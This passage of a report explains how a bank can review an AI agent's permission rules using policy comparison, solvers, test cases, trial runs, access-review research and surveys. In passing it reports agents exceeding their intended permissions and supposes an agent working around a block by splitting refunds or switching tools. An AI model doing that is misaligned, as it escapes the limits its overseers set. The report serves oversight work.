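The extra condition narrows the exception, so the permit covers more orders.

The solver also looks for orders that lost their discount and finds none, so the tool reports "more permissive" for discounts. It reports "equivalent" for refunds, whose rule is in the same file and didn't change. The other possible results are "less permissive" and "incomparable", which means each version allows something the other blocks.

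An approver who reads that a change is "more permissive" knows that it matters but not what it does. An example helps, such as an order for 73 limited-edition items that was blocked before the change and is now allowed. The approver can take that example to the business owner and ask whether the bank wants to allow such orders.

One example doesn't show how far the change goes, so the approver should also ask for its limits. The engineer can have the solver look for a newly allowed order of more than 200 items, and then for one without a limited-edition product. Neither exists, and these two results, together with the unchanged lower limit of 50 items, describe the whole change.

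A comparison can also show that a rule has become too strict. AWS's announcement of the toolkit describes a photo-sharing application in which one long permit lets people see their own photos and any public image. To make the permit easier to read, an engineer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. The new version seems to allow the same access, but the tool reports "less permissive" because the forbid stops owners from seeing their own private photos. When the engineer replaces the forbid with an "unless" clause on the permit for image files, the tool reports "equivalent".

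An approver can therefore ask for an "equivalent" result whenever an engineer describes a change as tidying up. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* documents a program that predates Cedar and makes a similar comparison, with a command for finding requests on which two policies disagree.

### Summaries of who has access

AWS first used solvers on the older permission language that controls access to its cloud. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes the tool, Zelkova. According to Torlak, it now runs a billion times a day. AWS contrasts Zelkova with a simulator that tests one request at a time.

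Zelkova's users still had to decide what to ask and write the question formally, which many couldn't do. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" In their example, a policy has three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organization 2.
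- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

The third statement changes what the other two allow, so checking each one separately isn't enough. The method instead produces a list of findings: access is open to requests from network A, requests from organization 2, and requests from network B that also come from organization 1.

The software uses only the values that the policy mentions instead of trying every possible request, since there are a trillion possible AWS account numbers alone. A request comes from network A, network B or somewhere else, and from organization 1, organization 2 or another one, which makes nine combinations. The software starts with the broadest description and divides it only where a more specific one is needed.

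The findings include all the access that the policy allows, but they can also include access that it denies. For example, the finding "Organization 2" includes requests from network B, which the policy denies. Overstating access is safer than understating it, because a reviewer who accepts every finding has accepted everything the policy allows.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies in use, with a median length of 91 lines. For 64% of these policies, the list contained at most a fifth of the theoretically possible findings. The researchers measured length and speed but did not test whether readers understood the result. AWS built the method into a product that runs again whenever a policy changes. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how the product asks customers which findings they intended, so they don't have to specify their intent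 beforehand.

AWS designed this summary for cloud resources, not for an agent's refunds, but the same approach would suit the bank's two rules. They mention two amounts and one yes-or-no value, which gives six combinations:

| Refund | `supervisor_approved` is false | `supervisor_approved` is true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | Allow | Allow |
| Above $500, up to $2,500 | Block | Allow |
| Above $2,500 | Block | Block |

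An approver who thought a supervisor could approve any amount would see the mistake in the bottom right corner of the table. With hundreds of rules, the table would be too large to read, and the bank would need a shorter list like the one for cloud access.

### What a proof leaves open

A solver can only compare rules with something written down, either another version of the rules or a stated property. If the old version was wrong, an equivalent new version is wrong in the same way. If nobody has written down that refunds should stop at weekends, no proof will reveal that the rules allow them then. AutoCedar's policies passed every check against their targets, yet nearly one in ten was wrong because its target was wrong.

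Properties about what must never happen are also too easy to satisfy. An empty rule set meets the requirement that no refund above $500 is paid without approval, because it allows no payments at all. The approver should also state what the rules must always allow, such as a $300 refund on a disputed charge at noon.

An engineer has to turn each property into a formula and may get it wrong. The approver can test this by asking the engineer to delete the forbid rule on refunds above $500 from a copy of the rules and run the check again. The solver should now find an unapproved refund, perhaps for $501. If it still reports that none exists, the formula doesn't express the property the approver asked about.

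Cedar's developers used random testing as well as proof. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs in Cedar's validator while trying to prove it correct, and 21 more in various parts of Cedar through random testing.

### Test cases written before the rules

A test case for an agent's rules consists of what has already happened, a request, and the decision the policy requires. Compliance staff can write these in ordinary language, and should do so before they see the rules or an explanation of them, because afterwards they may adopt the engineer's interpretation of the policy without noticing. Colorado's benefits system did much better on test cases written by the state, whose staff had also written the rules, than on those planned for the counties.

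Here are some cases for the retail bank. Unless the table gives another time, each request arrives at 11:00 UTC on a weekday:

| Earlier in the session | Request | Expected decision | Mistake the case would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Verify the caller's identity | Allow | No rule permits this tool |
| Nothing | Refund $500 | Allow | Approval is required from $500 instead of above $500 |
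| A supervisor approved charge A 31 minutes ago | Refund $800 on charge A | Block | Approvals last too long |
| A supervisor approved charge A 5 minutes ago | Refund $800 on charge B | Block | An approval for one charge works for another |
| A supervisor refused charge A 5 minutes ago | Refund $800 on charge A | Block | The rule checks that a supervisor answered, but not what the answer was |
| The agent verified the caller for this account 5 minutes ago | Two transfers of $30,000 at the same moment | Allow one, block the other | The running total leaves out unfinished transfers |
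| Nothing | Refund $300 at noon on a Sunday | Undecided | The policy doesn't mention weekends |

The approver can't complete the last row without a decision from the policy's owner. Finding that gap before anyone has written code is enough to make the exercise worthwhile.

Good test cases are close to a limit or change one detail of an allowed request. AWS warns that if a limit is off by one, the action affected is usually the one somebody wanted to prevent. A table of only typical requests wouldn't reveal the error.

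Someone still has to turn each row into a real request, and they can easily get the unit wrong. An engineer who thinks the refund tool counts in dollars, when it counts in cents, may write 500 in the test and 2500 in the rule, and the test will pass. Running some of the cases through a test copy of the refund system and checking how much money arrives would expose the mistake.

Software can rerun the table of test cases after every change. ai-tool-guard, a library for controlling agents' tools, can replay recorded tool calls and raise an error if a decision differs from the expected one. Another policy engine, whose manual is hosted on cljdoc, reads a file of requests with their expected outcomes. AWS has released an interpreter for exploring and testing the Dogwood language. It isn't meant for production, so the bank should repeat the cases on the engine it will use there.

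Test cases work for Dogwood's rules about past actions, where Cedar's proofs aren't available. But they check only the requests in the table, and ten independent yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether approvers who write such tables make better decisions.

### Trial runs without enforcement

A trial run tests a rule on real requests instead of invented ones. It is also the closest a bank can get to the outcomes analysis that supervisors recommend for models. In AWS's log-only mode, the engine evaluates a new permit or forbid rule on every live request and records the result, but the rule doesn't affect the decision. AWS also supports this mode for rules about past actions.

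AWS has two log-only settings, and confusing them could cost the bank money. An engineer can set one rule to log-only while the others remain in force. If the engineer sets the whole engine to log-only, the gateway enforces none of the engine's decisions, including those based on rules the bank approved long ago. An agent with access to real money would then be limited only by the payment software itself. The approver should ask which setting the bank is using.

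AWS counts how many requests each trial rule matched and how many decisions the rule would have changed. AWS treats the second number as the main signal for whether to enforce a rule. If it stays at zero, enforcing the rule wouldn't block current requests.

The number of decisions a trial rule would have changed helps an engineer avoid disruption, but it doesn't tell an approver whether the rule is right. If a forbid rule would have blocked 40 refunds, somebody who knows the policy has to check whether those refunds were improper or legitimate. Zero changes could mean that nobody broke the rule during the trial, or that the rule has a condition that can never be met. Sometimes the engine evaluates trial rules only partially, so the approver should also ask for the number of incomplete evaluations.

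The count can also be misleading when a bank tries two new rules at once, because AWS evaluates each one with the enforced rules but without the other trial rule. Suppose the bank tries a permit for refunding duplicate charges of up to $200 and a forbid on all refunds outside business hours. At 20:00 the agent requests a $150 refund for a duplicate charge, and the enforced rules block it. The log shows that the new permit would have allowed the refund and that the new forbid would have changed nothing. If both rules took effect, the forbid would override the permit and the refund would still be blocked.

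Trial runs are a good way to choose a threshold, such as the 0.2 confidence score in the bank's rule about Social Security numbers. AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks, then having people classify samples from the high, low and middle ranges. Compliance staff could do this. They should first confirm that the log includes low scores, because AWS says in one place that the metric covers only requests that matched the trial rule.

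### What 300 clean decisions establish

Suppose a compliance officer examines a random sample of n decisions from the trial and finds none wrong. If the true share of wrong decisions is p, and the sampled requests are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives:

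```
n · ln(1 − p)  =  ln 0.05  ≈  −3
```

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. With an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day, this means:

| Decisions checked, none wrong | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Finding no errors in 300 cases, which might take a compliance officer several days to check properly, doesn't rule out 100 wrong decisions a day, though the actual number may be far lower, even zero. If one of the 300 is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

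The bound also covers all calls together, so it may be a poor guide to errors among the calls that matter most. If refunds above $500 make up 2% of calls, a sample of 300 will contain about six. Six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% among large refunds. The bank would do better to draw a separate sample of 300 large refunds, which the agent would produce in less than two days.

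A random sample of 300 calls may miss rarer requests entirely. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 calls has only about a 3% chance of being included. If the rules handle it wrongly, the agent will still make that mistake about once a day. Test cases are better for such situations because the approver can include them on purpose.

The calculation also assumes that the sampled calls are independent and that future calls will resemble them. An agent that retries a failed refund 20 times produces 20 nearly identical calls, which provide little more evidence than one. Taking one call from each sampled session would reduce this duplication.

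Future calls may differ from those in the trial. A new model may split a large refund into small ones, and a holiday may bring requests that never came up during the trial. Someone trying to trick the agent will look for a request that works, however rare it was then. AWS warns that nobody can predict or guarantee a model's decisions.

Enforcement can change the agent's behaviour too. During the trial of a limit on refund attempts, the fourth attempt still goes through, so the agent moves on. Once the engine blocks that attempt, the agent may try a different amount or another tool, which the trial doesn't show. A solver's proof about the rules doesn't depend on how often a request occurs, so it remains valid when the agent's behaviour changes.

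### When to reopen an approval

An approval applies to particular rules, tools and policy wording. The bank should decide in advance which changes require another look:

| Change | Why the old approval may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The tool schema changes | A field may have disappeared or changed its meaning | Validation and the test cases |
| The agent gets a new tool | A broad permit may already cover it, or it may pay out money in a way that the refund limits don't cover | The agent's list of tools, and the questions to the solver |
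| An engineer adds a permit, or removes or narrows a forbid | The agent may be able to do more | Comparison with the last approved version |
| The written policy changes | Unchanged rules may now be wrong | Test cases based on the new text |
| The agent gets a new model or new instructions | It may make requests that the trial didn't include | The trial run |

Fully reviewing every edit would soon exhaust the reviewers. For its cloud permissions, AWS (2024) suggests that security teams automatically approve changes that meet their standards and examine the others more closely. One available check compares the old policy with the new one and fails if the new one grants more access. In AWS's example, the check fails because the new policy omits a condition that limited people to starting and stopping machines labelled as theirs.

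A bank could do something similar with its Cedar rules. An "equivalent" result would need no new signature. After a "less permissive" result, the business owner would check that legitimate requests still work. A "more permissive" or "incomparable" result would go to the approver with at least one concrete request. The bank should compare each new version with the last one the approver signed, because an engineer may have made several edits since then. It should also rerun the test cases after every edit to Dogwood rules about past actions, which the comparison doesn't support.

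Approvers should also know that when an engineer adds or updates one of those rules, AWS ends the open sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history. A customer who had already transferred $45,000 under the $50,000 cap could then transfer another $50,000. The bank may want to make such changes at a quiet time, or also enforce the cap in the payment software.

A new version of the written policy is the easiest trigger to miss, because nothing in the software changes. If compliance lowers the approval limit from $500 to $300 and nobody tells the engineers, every comparison will still report "equivalent". The policy's owner must therefore be responsible for reopening the approval.

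## Interviews and surveys on how organizations review permissions

The people who know a policy often forget to tell those who maintain the enforced rules when something changes. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators who controlled access to buildings or computer files. Six described times when nobody told them about a staff change that should have changed someone's access.

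The interviewees worked at two universities and three non-profit organizations, and the researchers found them through existing contacts. None worked for a for-profit company or a very large organization. Their organizations' rules mostly listed who could open which door or folder, so they were simpler than an agent's. The interviews therefore can't show how common a problem is in banks, but they show how reviews go wrong even when the rules are easy to read.

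### Policy makers and implementers

Bauer and colleagues divide the work between two roles. Policy makers know who should have access and have the authority to decide, but they usually can't see the rules being enforced. Implementers can see and change the rules, but often don't know the reasons for them. At the bank, the business owner and compliance staff are on the policy makers' side, and the engineer is the implementer.

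A policy maker who wants to check the rules has to ask an implementer for a list. Two administrators reviewed such lists for their department's doors once or twice a year. They occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access, which one of them attributed to a "slip of the finger" by the implementer.

Another administrator, David, sent lists to policy makers every month without being asked. The researchers doubted that this worked well, because Beth and Sara also received lists regularly but reviewed them only once or twice a year. A bank that sends its approver a monthly summary of an agent's rules can't assume that the approver reads it.

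Most implementers kept the e-mails requesting changes because they worried about being blamed for mistakes. These e-mails show who asked for a change, but not whether the rule does what they asked. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the software should require a reason before accepting a change. For the refund agent, the approver could then see why an engineer changed a limit, which a version history doesn't necessarily show.

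### Shared rules, exceptions and workarounds

Eleven of the 13 interviewees had at least one colleague who could change the same rules. One interviewee, Ralf, told his colleagues to report every change to him, and said his memory was his organization's most complete documentation. Fred, who had about ten such colleagues, had given up on knowing the current rules. He only checked that each request didn't conflict with the university's fairly loose general policy.

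All four implementers who discussed letting two separate groups control the same resource thought it was a bad idea. One of them allowed only one group to change the rules for each door. A bank could do the same with an agent's tools. If only one team can change the refund rules, another team that doesn't know about the business-hours limit can't add a permit that bypasses it.

None of the implementers liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. David refused to put any into the door system, so security guards kept a list of people they could let into certain rooms. The enforced rules stayed simple, but anyone who reviewed only those rules would wrongly conclude that the people on the guards' list couldn't get in. Someone approving a refund agent has a similar problem if staff can also make refunds by hand.

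Some policies were impossible to express in the systems the organizations had. Jerry, who managed a laboratory, normally let in only a few people but trusted many more to enter during a fire. He wanted access that worked only in emergencies and alerted him when someone used it. Kevin solved a similar problem by fitting keypads to laboratory doors. When someone called at night, he gave them the code over the phone and could change it the next day. But the keypads didn't identify who entered the code, which Kevin had given to many maintenance and security people.

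Such workarounds may be common in companies too. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people in a multinational company, warns that the people who make security decisions often don't see access problems or their consequences.

### Periodic access reviews

Many companies regularly check who has access to what, partly because regulations require it. In these access reviews, a manager or system owner goes through a list of employees' access rights and keeps or revokes each one. This is probably the closest established practice to approving an agent's rules, although the reviewer only judges whether each person needs each right and doesn't have to work out how rules combine.

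Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed practitioners about these reviews and identified five difficulties. A related thesis, Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, puts the number of practitioners in the field study at 19 and adds a survey of 49 more. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, explain the difficulties in more detail. Most of them have a likely equivalent for agents:

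| Difficulty | In an access review | For an agent's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Hundreds of reviewers may face hundreds of thousands of rights | Hundreds of rules may interact |
| Technical complexity | The name of a right may not explain what it allows | A tool's name may not explain what it does |
| Frequency | Some firms review every quarter instead of every year, in case too few people take part | Every rule change may need a signature |
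| Human error | Reviewers guess or make mistakes | Approvers may misread a rule |
| Exceptions | Someone covering for a colleague needs unusual access | One customer may have a higher refund limit |

Jaferian and colleagues concluded that a reviewer needs to know an employee's job, current rights and the history of those rights. They designed a screen called AuthzMap around this idea and compared it with two commercial review systems in a test with 340 participants (430 according to the thesis).

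Participants worked faster with AuthzMap in five of the seven tasks. They were more accurate in one task and less accurate in another. Better background information therefore saved time but had little effect on accuracy. Reviewers still had to make the judgment themselves, and AuthzMap helped accuracy much less than the calculated summaries of cloud permissions did.

### How often reviewers approve

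A doctoral thesis by Groll (2025) includes an analysis of a real access review at a large European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to decide on 71,464 access rights, an average of 84 each:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoked | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers approved 98.7% of the cases they decided. Most employees probably needed the access they had, so this rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. Finding out how many approvals were wrong requires a separate check.

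Groll and three colleagues built software to find mistaken approvals. It learns from each reviewer's decisions how that reviewer would probably have judged other cases. The simulated reviewers then vote on each approval, and votes from those with experience of similar cases count for more. In one large application, the software flagged 33 of 34,744 approvals, and experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a manager revoked the rights of two employees who had left the company, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four of their other rights. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

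The researchers had set the software to flag only the most suspicious approvals, so there may have been many more mistakes. Ten specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that, on average, 22.8% of access rights in medium and large organizations are excessive. If that were true of this company, reviewers should have revoked about 16,000 of the rights under review, but they revoked 887. These were only estimates, though, and none was about this company. Two of the four authors worked for Nexis, which sells access-review software, and Groll worked there at the time of the earlier study.

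Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment with known correct answers. They gave 102 students a one-page description of an imaginary marketing department and asked them to review 160 access rights, half of them excessive. The students kept 56% of the rights on average, when they should have kept 50%. About 22% of the rights remaining after the review were excessive. No real colleague would lose access, so the students had less reason than a manager to avoid revoking rights.

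Students who saw "reject" preselected for every right kept 52% of the rights, compared with 58% among students who saw nothing preselected. Their decisions weren't significantly more accurate, because they also rejected more rights that employees needed. Preselecting "accept" hardly changed the share of rights kept. A bank that pushes its approver to reject more rules might also see no significant gain in accuracy.

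Students who thought they had done well had generally done better than the others. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Both findings can hold, because Baumer and colleagues compared whole sessions by different people, while the capture-the-flag experiment compared confidence in single answers. Asking approvers how well a review went may help identify someone who is struggling, but it won't show which rule they misread.

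### Approving an agent's requests

Agents that ask permission before each action generate many more decisions than access reviews do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of the prompts are for harmless commands, so even careful users would likely approve most of them. When the agent presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39% of the time.

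Like approving a plan, signing an agent's permission rules happens less often and covers many later actions, which might encourage approvers to take more care. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at finding dangerous plans.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

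Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Still, the decline over a session suggests that repeated prompts made people less careful. The results agree with Yan's experiment, where people approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

Users can reduce permission prompts by writing standing rules. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing certain commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing every command. Some users may have intended this, but the rules look narrower than they are, so others may have allowed more than they meant to, even though they could presumably read code.

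*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, the prompt `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it can't show how often approval fails.

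More information can help. In an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved or refused an agent's requests using different displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| Log of events in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) |
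| The researchers' own design | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |

The log and the researchers' design contained the same facts, and the difference in their results could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information rather than arranging it better. Even with the best display, participants approved about one in four unsafe requests.

People can sound more careful when they describe how they decide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it suited the task, and how well they knew the agent. Trust and time pressure, they said, also affected how closely they looked. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

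These are different people from Anthropic's testers, so the two results don't contradict each other. But interviews can only show what people remember and are willing to report, so they miss dangerous commands that someone approved without noticing. No participant in either study was recruited as a compliance approver.

### Who decides what agents may do

Several surveys in 2026 asked who is responsible for agents' access. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

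Respondents named the main owner of decisions about how agents authenticate and access systems:

| Main owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Security | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% |
| IT | 19% |
| Identity and access team | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% |

Baron gives no figure for risk or compliance. Those departments may still take part without being the main owner, and IT staff might not know that they do. Fifty-three percent of respondents said their organization required human approval or review for sensitive actions, but this doesn't show what the reviewers saw or understood.

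The survey also suggests that many agents have no permission rules of their own for anyone to sign. Only 18% of respondents said an agent's access typically depended on the agent's own permissions, and 25% said it depended on predefined rules or automation. Another 23% said the agent used the permissions of the person making the request. An agent that uses an employee's permissions may be able to do anything the employee can, including things nobody considered when granting that access.

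Compliance staff may also know less about agents than IT staff do. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reports survey figures on which teams know what data agents can access: 71% for IT, 47% for compliance and 39% for legal. It adds that agents often get access through IT alone. The figures reflect what respondents believed about these teams, not tests of what the teams knew.

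An approver also needs a written policy to compare the rules with. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers auditors, security staff and people in related jobs. Of these, 38% said their organization had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, 30% said it had a limited one and 25% said it had none. The question was about AI in general, so even a comprehensive policy might only tell staff how to use chatbots. When asked how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know. ISACA is the respondents' professional association and sells AI training and qualifications, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, though a less direct one than a software vendor would have.

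### Agents that nobody has listed

Organizations also need to know which agents they have. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in a survey paid for by the security company Zenity, only 15% of respondents said more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was 26% to 50%. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organizations had agents exceed their intended permissions. That could mean an agent broke an enforced rule, or that the rule allowed something nobody had intended.

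Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the security chiefs it surveyed could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorized to do. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

Some respondents seem more confident than their other answers justify. Token Security, another vendor, paid for a survey of 418 IT and security respondents. Most enterprises reported good visibility of their agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that most of the same organizations had undiscovered agents.

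Baron found a similar tension. When asked whether agents had clearly defined identities and "appropriately scoped access", 57% of respondents were moderately or very confident, but 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% were confident and also agreed that agents often have excess access. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because someone who is moderately confident may still expect some excess access. But a high confidence figure is weak evidence that the rules are right.

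The evidence from finance is thinner. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a poll of finance professionals in which nearly everyone knew that their firm was using an AI agent, but a large majority said the firm had no working process for governing agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that many financial institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they use and what those agents are allowed to do. Without a list of its agents, a bank can't check whether someone has approved the rules for each one. The paper partly blames the lack of a shared vocabulary, a problem it says American regulators made worse by leaving agents out of their model risk guidance.
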